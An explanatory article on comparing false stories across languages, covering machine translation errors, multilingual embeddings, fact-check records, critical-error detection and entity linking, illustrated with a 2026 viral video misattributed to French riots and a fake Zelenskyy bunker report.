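# Comparing False Stories Across Languages: Machine Translation, Entity Linking and Gaps in Coverage

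## What is compared, and the steps involved

Researchers who study false stories online often have to compare texts in languages they cannot read. A rumour may start in Spanish and turn up in Turkish and Thai a week later, while the only fact-check of it is in English. A claim is a single checkable statement about the world, and a fact-check is a published article in which an organisation examines a claim and gives a verdict on it. Researchers use software that translates texts or turns them into numbers, and they search archives of fact-checks. Both the software and the archives serve some languages far better than others.

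A false story that spread in October 2026 is a good example. It used a slightly older video of street vendors on the Gran Vía in Madrid selling football shirts, handbags and other goods. On 17 and 18 October, protests in France turned into riots and looting, and a few days later accounts on several platforms shared the video as footage of looted goods on sale in France. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, in *Cómo un vídeo del "top manta" en la Gran Vía de Madrid* (2026), counted about thirty such posts in 13 languages: English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Japanese, Thai, Turkish, Chinese, Macedonian, Telugu, Polish and Korean. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, posted one of them. The posts had about 1.2 million views on X, 1.1 million on Meta's platforms and 200,000 on TikTok.

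Researchers ask whether a story like this is the same in each language, whether anyone has checked it, and where it has spread.

Deciding whether two versions tell the same story is already difficult. Kiyama (2026), in *フランス暴動の略奪品が路上で販売？*, examined the Japanese posts for the Japan Fact-check Center. Their writers had added that the goods were genuine luxury brands at 80 to 90 percent off, and that the sellers showed videos of the looting as proof of the goods' origin. One post used a different picture, which Kiyama traced to Canal Street in New York. In South Korea, 서 (2026), in *매장 털어 명품백 90% 할인?*, repeated the discount for the newspaper Electronic Times, but wrote only that people presumed the footage dated from after the protests. These versions could count as one story, two or three, depending on how much detail a researcher wants them to share.

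Several organisations have checked it, and their five fact-checks are in Spanish, English and Japanese. Maldita.es published on 21 October, and Lead Stories in the United States published *Video Shows Madrid Street Vendors NOT Paris Looters* (2026) the same day, crediting Maldita.es. Anika K's *This Video Doesn't Show Goods Looted by French Protesters* (2026) appeared on the Indian site The Quint on 22 October. Kiyama followed on 27 October, and the British organisation Full Fact published *Video shows street vendors in Spain* (2026) on 29 October. Their verdict applies only to the footage. Kiyama notes that stolen goods were in fact appearing on French online marketplaces and that the government had called in Amazon and other companies about it. A post with no video that merely reports looted goods on sale therefore makes a different claim, which may well be true.

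The date the story began to spread is uncertain. Maldita.es found the video on X from 12 October, Lead Stories from 11 October, and Full Fact found it online by 29 September. All three dates fall before the riots, so the verdict is the same, but a timeline of the video's spread would start on a different date depending on which fact-check the researcher read. View counts also depend on what the researcher includes. Kiyama found more than 900,000 views on each of two Japanese posts, one with the Madrid video and one with the New York picture, so counting both as the same story would roughly double its Japanese view count.

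### False stories and intent

The terms for false content overlap, and researchers use them inconsistently. *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective* (Erdocia and Walsh, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading content shared without intent to harm, and disinformation as such content created and spread deliberately for political, financial or social ends. *Monolingual and Multilingual Misinformation Detection for Low-Resource Languages* (Wang, Zhang and Rajtmajer, 2024) adopts a definition of fake news, a narrower term, as fabricated information that imitates the form of news without the organisation or intent behind real reporting. However, the same survey defines misinformation as content that someone created deliberately, regardless of who shares it later, which is close to Erdocia and Walsh's definition of disinformation.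 Wang and colleagues also found that computer scientists often used "misinformation" and "fake news" interchangeably. Because usage varies this much, a dataset's label does not reliably show what kind of content it contains.

Another story from October 2026 fits the definition of fake news well. Lead Stories' *Toronto Sun Did NOT Report That Zelenskyy Bought '$42M Underground Nuclear Bunker'* (2026) describes a website that posed as the Canadian newspaper and reported that Ukraine's president had bought a bunker in Canada. Костенко (2026), in *Бункер Зеленського в Канаді*, reported that a Ukrainian government centre had attributed the story to Russian special services and to Doppelgänger, a large disinformation operation. There is strong evidence of deliberate deception, since somebody had to build a counterfeit news site, but that evidence comes from outside the story's text.

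Researchers usually have no evidence of intent, because a typical collection of posts records only the text, time and platform. Someone who believes the bunker story and someone paid to spread it can post the same sentence, and both may do so in the same afternoon. Erdocia and Walsh accept that intent matters for law and policy, but they treat misinformation and disinformation together because the two circulate together in practice. "False story" is the safer general term, with "disinformation" kept for cases with evidence of deliberate deception.

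### The steps

Projects differ, and few include every step below, but the order is fairly standard.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Links, keywords, platform data, fact-check archives | Posts, articles and fact-checks with dates and sources |
| Identify the language | A text | One or more language labels, often with probabilities |
| Translate or embed | A text and its language label | An English version, or a list of numbers |
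| Link names | Names of people, places and organisations | Entries in a knowledge base |
| Match | A post and a collection of other texts | A ranked list of candidates, or a yes or no |
| Judge | A claim, sometimes with evidence | A label such as "false" |
| Count | Matched texts with dates, languages and places | Totals, timelines and maps |

Each step uses the output of earlier ones, so an early mistake carries into later steps. If the software misidentifies a text's language, the translation may be nonsense, and the match then fails for a reason the final count doesn't show.

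In *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) describe a collection they prepared for a public competition on finding existing fact-checks. For each post they store an identifier, the time and platform, the text, any words software could read in attached images, and the fact-checkers' verdict. The text comes with an English machine translation and a list of detected languages. In one of their examples the words in the image are plainly Spanish, but the software's probability for Spanish is only 0.67, with 0.28 for Catalan. Short posts full of names are hard to label by language, as are posts that mix two languages in a sentence.

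Video is even harder for a method that reads only text. In the Madrid case, the best evidence of the location was a Metro sign 13 seconds into the video and the word "Madrid" on a passing bus, both of which a researcher who collects only captions would miss.

Entity-linking software matches "Zelenskyy", the Danish "Zelenskyj" and the Ukrainian "Зеленського" to one entry in a database such as Wikidata. Matching whole claims takes more than shared names, because posts and fact-checks often use different words. Peng and colleagues give the example of a German post about an "occupier statute" that would supposedly lapse if fewer than half of voters turned out. The matching fact-checked claim is "Germany is an occupied country", which the post implies but doesn't state.

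Judging whether a post is false is a separate task from matching it to a claim. If the post matches a claim that somebody has already checked, the researcher can reuse that verdict. Otherwise a person or a program must judge the post. Wang and colleagues describe three kinds of program: classifiers that use features such as word frequencies, classifiers that use the lists of numbers described below, and large language models that receive the text with an instruction. Where a language has few labelled examples, developers often train the classifier on another language and hope that it also works on the first. This is called cross-lingual transfer.

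### Machine translation

A machine translation system is a program trained on a very large number of texts, many of them paired with human translations. It produces a translation piece by piece, choosing each word or part of a word based on the original sentence and the translation so far. Most systems give only one translation, so if a Spanish word has two possible meanings, the English reader sees the one the system picked and gets no warning about the other.

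Many researchers translate first, turning every text into one language, nearly always English, before they compare anything. They can then use the best English tools on material in any language and read the results themselves. Fact-checkers do something similar by hand. To show that the Madrid video had nothing to do with France, Lead Stories quoted the original Spanish caption in an automatic translation by Grok, the AI model built into X. The translation was good and kept the full complaint about vendors blocking a busy Madrid pavement.

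Other phrases translate less well. One Spanish post in the collection of Peng and colleagues accuses "la siniestra" of profiting from chaos. The phrase is an old term for the left hand, used here as a jibe at the political left. Google Translate produced "the sinister". An English reader can tell who is being accused only because the next sentence of the post names the left.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

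The alternative is to skip translation and compare the texts as numbers. A multilingual embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network produces from a text. Developers train the network on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, often translations of each other, and adjust it until it produces similar lists for the sentences in each pair and dissimilar lists for unrelated sentences. No single number has a meaning a person could name, so the comparison uses the whole list.

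The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. For lists *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The dot means: multiply the first numbers together, then the second numbers, and so on, and add up the results. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose a network gave only three numbers per text, with these invented values:

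- the bunker claim in English: (1, 2, 2)
- the bunker claim in Danish: (2, 1, 2)
- the Spanish caption of the Madrid video: (2, −2, 1)

Each list has length 3, because the squares of its numbers (1, 4 and 4, in some order) add up to 9, and the square root of 9 is 3. For the English and Danish texts, the top line is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8, and dividing by 3×3 gives a similarity of 0.89. For the English and Spanish texts, the top line is 1×2 + 2×(−2) + 2×1 = 0, so the similarity is 0. The maximum similarity is 1, which two lists reach when they point in the same direction. Doubling every number in a list changes its length but not its direction, so (2, 4, 4) scores 1 against (1, 2, 2).

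A high score is evidence that two texts are about the same thing, but they may still make different claims. Juul (2026), in *Canadisk medie misbrugt*, headed a Danish fact-check "Nej, Zelenskyj har ikke købt en bunker" ("No, Zelensky has not bought a bunker"). The headline and the false claim share a person, an object and a price, so a network may well place them close together. No particular score establishes that two texts make the same claim, so researchers either choose a cut-off, which is a judgement about how much variation to allow, or rank the candidates and have a person read the first few. Competitions often grade the ranking by success@10, the share of posts with at least one correct fact-check among the first ten results.

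### What a fact-check record contains

Fact-checks come in many layouts, so a program cannot easily tell which sentence of an article is the claim and which is the verdict. ClaimReview partly solves this problem with a set of named fields from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages. Fact-checkers put these fields in the code of their articles, where software can read them. The main fields appear below, filled in from one fact-check of the Madrid video as an example.

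| Field | What it holds | Full Fact's fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| claimReviewed | The claim, as the fact-checker summarises it | "A video shows people selling items looted in France during nationwide unrest" |
| reviewRating | The verdict, in words and sometimes also as a number | False |
| author | The organisation that did the checking | Full Fact |
| datePublished | The date of the article | 29 October 2026 |
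| url | The address of the article | A link to the page |
| itemReviewed | Who made the claim, when, and where it appeared | The posts with the video |

The first field is somewhat unreliable because it holds a summary, and fact-checkers summarise differently. Full Fact described the claim as being about France, Lead Stories described it as being about Paris, and Kiyama included the discount. Two records can therefore differ in wording, and even in content, when the posts behind them carried the same video.

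The last field is especially useful to researchers. Peng and colleagues used links in ClaimReview data, and the warnings that Facebook and Instagram attach to posts, to pair posts with fact-checked claims. Those pairs are reliable because a fact-checker made the connection. But fact-checkers link only some of the posts they see, and they are less likely to see posts in other languages, so many true pairs across languages are missing. The usual fields also don't record every country where a claim circulated, so researchers who want that information have to find the posts themselves.

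### Low-resource languages and missing records

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, labelled data or software compared with English. Erdocia and Walsh put roughly 90 percent of the world's 7,000 or more living languages in this group, but the boundary is loose. Wang and colleagues count only English, Spanish, German, Japanese, French, Arabic and Mandarin Chinese as high-resource. By that definition, seven of the thirteen languages of the Madrid video are low-resource, including Korean and Russian, though few people who work on Russian would describe it that way. A language can be low-resource even if it has many speakers or official status. Telugu has tens of millions of speakers, and Irish is the first official language of Ireland but has only a marginal place in the datasets used to build translation and detection tools.

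Scarce data makes software more likely to lose or change part of a claim when moving it between languages. Many false stories also go unrecorded, because fact-checkers are unevenly spread across languages and few people monitor the smaller ones. Erdocia and Walsh describe an Irish-language news site in the Pravda network, a pro-Russian operation that copies its content into dozens of languages. Fact-checkers learned of the site through informal contacts with one another, because nobody was systematically watching for false stories in Irish. Without those contacts, a dataset would have omitted the site, and a researcher might have concluded that the network had not targeted Irish speakers.

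The two problems can produce the same search result. If someone uses a Telugu post with the Madrid video to search a fact-check archive and finds nothing, the archive may have no fact-check of the video, or it may have one in Spanish and the software failed to match the claim.

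## How machine translation changes a claim

A match can also fail because translation has changed the post's claim. For fact-checking, a translation is good enough if it has the same truth conditions as the original, meaning that it would be true in the same circumstances, even if it reads badly. A critical translation error changes those truth conditions. The sentence containing the error is often fluent, so someone who can't read the original has no reason to suspect a mistake.

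### Maldita.es' tests of X

Since late April 2026, X has used Grok to translate posts automatically into the language in each user's settings. Maldita.es tested the feature that August after users complained about it (*¿En España, en Italia o en Francia?*, 2026).

One complaint concerned a Spanish post with two million views. It had a video of a supposed clash with police and opened with a Spanish flag and the words "En España". French users saw a French flag and "En France" instead, and one pointed out that no French police officer dresses like the ones in the video. Maldita.es switched its own account to French and got the same result. When it switched to Italian, the post opened with an Italian flag and "In Italia".

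The software moved two other Spanish posts to Italy in the same way, and in one of them it changed "una mujer española" (a Spanish woman) to an Italian woman. In a post about a supposed fight in Alcoy, near Alicante, it kept the right town but changed the flag to a French or German one, depending on the settings. The new country matched the reader's language each time. This suggests the software was adapting the posts for a new audience, as an advertising translator might swap a local example, rather than misreading a word.

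A different kind of error affected a post with more than four million views that asked "¿Cuál es tu opinión sobre Israel?" (What is your opinion on Israel?). According to screenshots and videos from several users, the author seemed to answer the question in the English version. The answer praised Israel as resilient and culturally vibrant, recommended empathy and dialogue on all sides, and ended by asking for the reader's view. Another user complained that his Persian post about operatives of "the evil Mohammad" had become, in English, a post about evil Zionist and Jewish operatives.

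The evidence for these last two cases is weaker. By the time Maldita.es tested the Israel question, X was translating it correctly, though a community note (a correction that users write and rate) still warned readers about the earlier translation. Maldita.es saw the country changes itself. These cases don't show how often such errors occur, since Maldita.es was looking for mistakes and started from users' complaints.

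### How an error becomes a new false story

The person who published the police post wrote "Spain", but a French reader saw a false claim about France under that person's name. If the reader shares a screenshot, the French text spreads separately, and a correction under the Spanish post won't reach the people who see it. A researcher who downloads the original posts will find only the Spanish text, and a French fact-checker who receives the screenshot won't find anyone who wrote the French claim. Several of the posts that Maldita.es examined attacked immigration to Spain, so changing the country could make them look like evidence in another country's debate.

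Screenshots of this kind did spread in India. Narendra Modi, the prime minister, had posted Republic Day greetings in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, and wished its people prosperity. NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"* gives both the post and Grok's translation. Grok changed Republic Day to Independence Day and added a claim that the Maldivian government was involved in campaigns against India. A fact-check of the screenshot would have to explain that X displayed those words but Modi never wrote them.

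Accurate translation also spreads false stories. *Grok's automatic translation in X expands the reach of disinformation*, a StopFake report on ten countries from April to June 2026, describes a Russian post with a manipulated video of Ukraine's president. The post received more than 20,000 likes, and comments from speakers of other languages suggested that the translation feature had helped it spread. StopFake also found a deliberate mistranslation, which somebody had added to a real 2024 speech by the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar. In the speech he criticised his own country's government, but the false translation had him attacking the president of the European Commission. A researcher who has only the translated text can't tell a software error from a forgery.

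### Sorting the errors

*When Machine-generated Mistranslation on Social Media Becomes Misinformation* (Al Sharou, 2025) analyses four translation errors on Facebook and Instagram that made the news, and describes several from earlier research. *False* (2024), a fact-check by Annie Lab, a project at the University of Hong Kong, corrects the Chinese subtitles on a Donald Trump speech. A person may have written those subtitles, but machine translation can lose the same detail.

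| What changed | Original | Translation | Effect on a verdict | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | English: "we cannot burden people with a carbon tax" | Chinese: we cannot impose a carbon tax to lessen people's burden | The speaker still opposes the tax, but the tax now lightens the burden | Al Sharou |
| Name | Burmese: Xi Jinping | English: "Mr. Shithole" | Nobody can check the claim until someone restores the name | Al Sharou |
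| Place | Spanish: "En España" | French: "En France" | A correct location becomes a false one | Maldita.es |
| Period | English: no attack comparable to 9/11 during Trump's presidency | Chinese: we were not attacked | A claim about four years becomes a denial of 9/11 | Annie Lab |
| Event | English: the Thai king's birthday | Thai: "King's Memorial Day" | A true announcement now implies that the king is dead | Al Sharou |
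| Everyday phrase | Arabic: "good morning" | Hebrew: "attack them" | A greeting, with nothing to check, becomes a threat | Al Sharou |
| Tone | English: "your killing the f***ing planet" | Arabic: "may the damn planet kill you" | An accusation becomes a curse, and neither would get a verdict | Al Sharou |
| Added text | Instagram profile: "Palestinian", a flag, "Praise be to God" | English: adds "terrorists" | A self-description becomes an accusation | Al Sharou |

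Al Sharou calls the carbon tax sentence a complete reversal, which slightly overstates the change, because the speaker rejects the tax in both versions. A fact-checker would reach the same verdict from either text on whether the speaker opposed the tax, but different verdicts on what the speaker thinks carbon taxes do to people.

No row shows a translation that simply dropped "not", and recent systems seldom drop one. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small open models on 216 sentences, each in a positive and a negative version, translated between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The models kept the positive or negative sense in at least 97 percent of translations from English and at least 93 percent into English, and did slightly worse on the negative versions. But the test used easy negations. It left out words such as "never"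 and "nothing", verbs such as "think" and "believe", and slang. Most researchers also need translations into English, and fact-check archives are full of negative sentences. If a program dropped both negatives from the Danish headline "Nej, Zelenskyj har ikke købt en bunker" ("No, Zelenskyy has not bought a bunker"), the English version would repeat the false story.

A hedge lost in translation is harder to notice. The Korean newspaper report on the Madrid video said only that people presumed it was filmed after the protests. If the translation left out "presumed", the report would state this as fact, and a fact-checker could fairly mark it as false.

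Machine translation gets numbers wrong partly because languages express them differently. The Spanish "billón" is a million million, so translating it as the English "billion" makes the sum a thousand times too small. Chinese shops advertise discounts by the share of the price the buyer still pays, so "8折" means 20 percent off, and translating it as "80 percent off" overstates the discount. Whether such an error changes the verdict depends on the claim. The story about Zelensky's bunker is false whatever the price, but mistranslating "billón" can change whether a claim about the size of an aid package is true.

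Idiom and irony are hard to translate because a system can get the words right and still lose the meaning. In a 2022 study of English headlines translated into Tamil, which Al Sharou summarises, 20 percent of general and ambiguous headlines lost their meaning, compared with 30 percent of sarcastic and specialised ones. One headline in the second group mocked Trump for rushing to defend the commentator Tomi Lahren while ignoring "real victims". In the Tamil version, he came early to protect her, ignoring the real victims. The facts are nearly the same, so a verdict on what Trump did might still apply, but the mockery is much weaker. The systems in that study are now old, and they also failed fairly often on ordinary headlines.

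The "good morning" error had the worst consequences. In 2017, police detained a Palestinian construction worker for several hours because of the Hebrew translation of his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the original.

Machine translation may add a word only when certain other elements appear in the source. On Instagram, "Praise be to God" was translated correctly when a user entered it alone, and "terrorist" appeared only when the user also included the word "Palestinian" and the flag. Meta, which owns Instagram, blamed a technical bug. Al Sharou thinks it plausible that the system had learned the association from biased training texts, which would be consistent with the error appearing only in that context. Automatic translation of speech can also add words. SoraNews24 (2025) reported that an automatic Japanese dub of the introduction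 to Jimmy Kimmel's talk show included the line "Well now, kill him", although the original dialogue had no "him".

### A school reopening without a country

A translation can be correct word for word and still lose part of a claim. *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiClaim, a large collection of posts and fact-checks, all machine-translated into English. The paper gives the example of a Bengali claim that reads, in English, "Educational institutions are reopening from January 18."

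The sentence can't be true or false until someone fills in a country and a year. The post's date gives the year in either language. The Bengali text also hints strongly at the country, since most people who write in Bengali about schools without naming a place are writing about Bangladesh. Translating the post into English removes this hint, because it came from the choice of language. The hint isn't conclusive even in Bengali, since the post could be about the Indian state of West Bengal, where people also speak Bengali.

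If the Bangladeshi government had announced the date and the Kenyan government had not, the same English sentence would be true as a translation of the Bengali post and false as a translation of a Swahili post from Nairobi. A program that compares only the English texts would give the two posts a cosine similarity of 1, and a researcher might count them as one story that had spread from Asia to Africa.

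A translator could add "in Bangladesh", but that would be a guess, like the one that placed the Spanish police in France. It is safer to keep the original text, language label, date and any location beside the translation, and to use them when comparing claims. Pikuliak and colleagues suggest that some same-language bias, a search method's tendency to return results in the query's language, may even be useful for claims like this.

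### Why average scores miss a one-word reversal

Developers usually report translation quality as an average score over many sentences. Older scores such as BLEU and chrF count how many words or character sequences a translation shares with a human translation. Newer ones such as COMET use a neural network trained on people's quality ratings.

Counting matching words can score a false translation above a true one, as a sentence used by Nguyen and colleagues shows. Suppose the correct translation is "Schneider did not testify via videolink from a USAF base in his homeland". If a system drops "not", all 12 remaining words appear in the correct version, so the false sentence scores 100 percent. Another system might write "Schneider did not give evidence by video link from an American air base at home". This is a good translation, but only 5 of its 15 words appear in the correct version, so it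 scores 33 percent. BLEU also counts sequences of up to four words, which would lower the false sentence's score a little, but it would still score much higher than the true one.

Averaging across sentences then hides the remaining error. The false sentence is missing one of the 13 words in the correct version, or 7.7 percent. In a test of 1,000 sentences with no other mistakes, that lowers the average score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

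Neural scores compare meanings to some extent, but Nguyen and colleagues cite reports that these scores also misjudge negation. Their own study used both kinds of score only for general quality and had a language model judge whether the translation kept each "not". *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) likewise describes BLEU and COMET as too coarse to detect errors that change meaning.

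### Detecting critical errors

The most direct method is to train a program to label each translation as having a critical error or not. Chopra and colleagues compared such detectors with general language models on three sets of English sentences and their German translations. Two of the sets, WMT-21 and WMT-22, come from an annual machine translation conference. The third, SynCED-EnDe 2025, consists largely of errors that its makers deliberately inserted and then checked by hand.

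About 94 percent of the WMT-22 translations have no critical error, so a program that approved everything would be right 94 percent of the time and useless. Chopra and colleagues therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of errors the program flags, TN the number of good translations it passes, FP the number of good translations it flags, and FN the number of errors it misses. A perfect program scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. A program that approves every translation scores 0 by convention.

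| Method | WMT-21 | WMT-22 | SynCED-EnDe 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, a smaller text model | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with instructions only | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after extra training | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, after extra training | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

The high scores on SynCED-EnDe are only weakly reassuring, because deliberately inserted errors tend to be clear. Chopra and colleagues attribute the low scores on WMT-21, where even the best method reached only 0.51, to subtler changes of meaning, which a careful human reader is also likely to miss. The extra training used examples from the same three collections, so performance on social media posts could well be lower. The GPT and Llama models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a good result in English and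 German would still be weak evidence of how well they handle Telugu.

A language model needs no special training to act as a judge, and it works fairly well when the question is narrow. Nguyen and colleagues altered models internally to make them add or drop a negation, then asked GPT-5.6-Terra whether the negation, and nothing else, had changed in the output. It agreed with human annotators on 93.7 percent of 1,728 outputs. The judge accepted 106 outputs that people rejected and rejected only 3 that people accepted, so it was too lenient about other changes in content.

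Some judges also need a correct translation for comparison, which a researcher won't have for a newly collected post. *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages* (2025) supplies one in its instructions for GPT-4o, which include an invented example where a "groundbreaking" discovery becomes "einfache" (simple) in German.

Back-translation checks a translation by translating it back into the original language and comparing the result with the original text. It would catch "En France", which would come back as "In France", but it can miss an idiom that both steps translate literally. The Spanish "la siniestra", a jibe at the left that became "the sinister", might come back as "la siniestra", making the translation look correct.

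Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, combine back-translation with questions. Their program extracts the facts from an English sentence and writes questions about them. It then answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. The score is the average similarity of the answers:

AskQE = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N) / N

N is the number of questions, and D is the similarity between the two answers to a question, measured for instance by the words they share. On Covid-19 texts with deliberate errors, sentences with a spelling mistake scored 0.815 on average, and sentences with an altered meaning scored 0.496. The method had difficulty detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", so it may well miss hedges lost in translation too.

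Natural errors were much harder to separate by severity. On biomedical texts that professional translators had marked, translations with critical errors averaged 0.688, and those whose worst mark was neutral averaged 0.736. Part of the problem is that the score is an average across questions. Suppose a translated post names the wrong country, so that one of four pairs of answers is "Spain" and "France", and the other three pairs are identical. The post scores 0.75, which is above the 0.736 average for translations with nothing worse than a neutral mark.

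Ki and colleagues also simulated a user who accepts or rejects each translation based on its score. AskQE led to the right decision 75.75 percent of the time, compared with 68.85 percent for a plain back-translation score and 63.77 percent or less for two widely used neural scores. However, a much cruder rule, with a threshold of five mismatched answers, reached 74.19 percent. The program generated only 3.4 questions per text on average, so that rule must have accepted nearly every translation. AskQE's advantage over trusting every translation therefore seems small. A threshold of one mismatch, which is closer to what a fact-checker would want, gave the right decision only 42 percent of the time, presumably because answers often differ in wording even when the meaning is the same.

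Chopra and colleagues tested only translations from English, as did Ki and colleagues. A researcher who reads posts translated into English would need good questions and answers in the language of the post. For a low-resource language, the software that produces them is likely to be weak as well.

### English to Urdu and English to Spanish

Machine translations need much more checking in some languages than in others. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, translate 30 English sentences into Urdu and 30 into Spanish. Three bilingual language specialists for each language decided by majority vote whether each translation kept the important meaning. In Urdu, 28 translations had a major error and the other 2 produced no majority. In Spanish, 5 had a major error, 24 were fine and 1 produced no majority.

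Thirty sentences is a small sample, but sampling error does not explain the difference between the languages. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true error rate is about 79 to 98 percent for Urdu and about 7 to 34 percent for Spanish. A larger model would probably do better in Urdu, but these were clean, edited sentences, and posts with slang and spelling mistakes are harder to translate.

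Bao and Carpuat also tested GPT-5.2 as a judge of the reasoning that Qwen3-8B writes out before it translates. The specialists confirmed 176 of its 189 error flags for Urdu (93.1 percent) but only 29 of 58 for Spanish (50 percent). A likely reason for the difference is that the Urdu reasoning was so bad that almost any flag would have been correct. In Spanish, where errors were rarer, GPT-5.2 often flagged reasonable choices. These percentages don't account for the errors it failed to flag.

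This difference affects comparisons between the two languages. If a researcher uses such a model to translate an English claim into both languages and then searches for matching posts, the Urdu search will often be for a different claim. Finding fewer Urdu matches would then be weak evidence that the story spread less among Urdu speakers.

### Translation inside a model's reasoning

Language models may also translate a claim when a researcher hasn't asked them to. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, and they tend to do so in English even when the question is in another language. In effect they translate the question first, but they produce no separate English translation to check.

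In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) took the wrong answers that the model QwQ-32B gave when it reasoned in English, and had another model judge which ones came from a mistranslation that reasoning in the original language would have avoided. On school mathematics problems, the share was 77 percent for low-resource languages and 30 percent for high-resource ones. On much harder science questions, it ranged from 33 to 44 percent. These are shares of the wrong answers only, so if a model got 10 percent of a set of problems wrong and 77 percent of those errors came from mistranslation, translation would have caused errors on about 8 percent of the whole set.

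Saji and colleagues found that reasoning in English gave more correct answers overall, especially on hard questions, so forcing the model to reason in the original language is not a simple fix. Their tests covered only mathematics and science, and mistranslated test questions can distort such results. Translation errors are probably more likely to affect a false story than a sum, since the story may depend on a joke, a hedge or a local name.

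Reading a model's English reasoning is of limited help in finding translation errors, because a wrong step may not affect the translation, and the translation may be wrong even when the reasoning looks sound. In one Spanish translation that Bao and Carpuat examined, the reasoning rendered "a chick's down" as "plumilla", a pen nib, instead of "plumón", and the mistake appeared in the translation. But of the reasoning errors that specialists confirmed, they found only 41 percent reflected in the Urdu translations, compared with 84 percent in the Spanish. Small corrections to the reasoning barely affected translation quality, and larger ones had mixed results.

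A model can also keep a "not" in its translation and then overlook it. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37 to 71 percent of answers were the same as without the "not" (in this example, Madrid). Few people would ask such a question, and judging a written claim is a different task. But fact-checkers write headlines such as "Toronto Sun Did NOT Report That Zelenskyy Bought '$42M Underground Nuclear Bunker'", and a model that overlooks the "NOT" will mistake the correction for the false story.

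## Linking names to the same person, place or event

Names let researchers compare two texts without fully translating either. If a Thai post and a Polish post both name France, a program can record the match even if it would mistranslate the rest. But a person's name can be spelled many ways, and different people can share a name. Entity linking deals with both problems by replacing each name with an identifier, usually from Wikidata, the free database that connects Wikipedia's language editions.

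### From a name to an identifier

Take the sentence "Two climbers died on Everest". A linking program goes through four steps:

1. It finds the mention, here "Everest".
2. It lists candidate entries, often with an alias table, which records the names that Wikipedia and Wikidata use for each entry. The candidates for "Everest" include the mountain and a 2015 film.
3. It ranks the candidates by how well they fit the context. "Climbers" fits the mountain, but it fits the film too.
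4. It returns the identifier of the best candidate, or "no entry" if none is good enough.

Current software such as *LELA* (2026), a Python library, offers a choice of tools for each stage.

De Cao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Multilingual Autoregressive Entity Linking*, introduced a standard method called mGENRE. They trained a language model on more than 700 million Wikipedia links in 105 languages. Given a text with one mention marked, the model writes the name of the matching entry piece by piece, with a label for the name's language. The probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

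p(name | text) = p(y₁ | text) × p(y₂ | y₁, text) × … × p(y_N | y₁ … y_N₋₁, text)

Here y₁ to y_N are the pieces, and each probability depends on the text and on the pieces already written. Since an entry can have names in many languages, the program can add them up:

score(entry) = sum of p(name | text) over all the entry's names

Suppose the film's English title scores 0.35, and the mountain's English, Italian and Russian names score 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The film has the highest-scoring single name, but the mountain ranks first when the scores for its names are added, with 0.60 to the film's 0.35. Adding scores helps most in languages that were not in the training data for linking. On seven such languages, it reached 66 percent accuracy, compared with 42 percent for the best version that didn't add scores. It made almost no difference for languages in the training data.

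With 89 million names to search, the program extends only the ten most promising partial names at each step, so it can lose the right answer. In a Turkish text about the 2009 Miss Universe contest, the model began with "2009" and could no longer reach the correct title, which ends with the year. It returned the Junior Eurovision Song Contest 2009 instead.

An identifier is more useful than a spelling for matching names across languages. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (2025) matched "Mount Everest", the Italian "Il monte Everest" and the Chinese "珠穆朗玛峰" to one Wikidata entry, Q513. The Russian "Джомолунгма" has the same entry. The Chinese and Russian names come from the Tibetan one, Chomolungma, so even a perfect conversion into Latin letters would not produce "Everest". The matching was easy because the names came from Wikipedia pages that already had links. For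 a social media post, a program has to work out the link from the text.

### Comparing stories by their names

*News Deja Vu* (2024), a tool for finding old news articles that resemble new ones, treats two articles as covering the same event if what they describe happened within a day and involved the same or closely related names. A simple way to measure shared names is to divide the number of entities that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either:

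overlap = shared entities / total entities

Suppose an English post reads "The Toronto Sun reports that Zelenskyy bought a bunker in Canada", and a Danish version leaves out the newspaper. The English post has three entities (the Toronto Sun, Zelenskyy and Canada), and the Danish one has only the last two. The overlap is 2/3, or 0.67, even if the two languages spell the president's name differently.

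"Trump withdraws the US from the Iran nuclear deal" and "Trump keeps the US in the Iran nuclear deal" are opposite claims, but both name Trump, the United States and the deal, so their overlap is 3/3, or 1. The measure doesn't account for verbs, negation or who did what to whom.

Comparing linked names can also miss a match. Full Fact's summary of the claim about the Madrid video mentions only France, and Lead Stories' summary mentions only Paris, so the overlap is 0. Wikidata records that Paris is in France, so a program could count the two as related, but it would then also match many unrelated posts about Paris and France.

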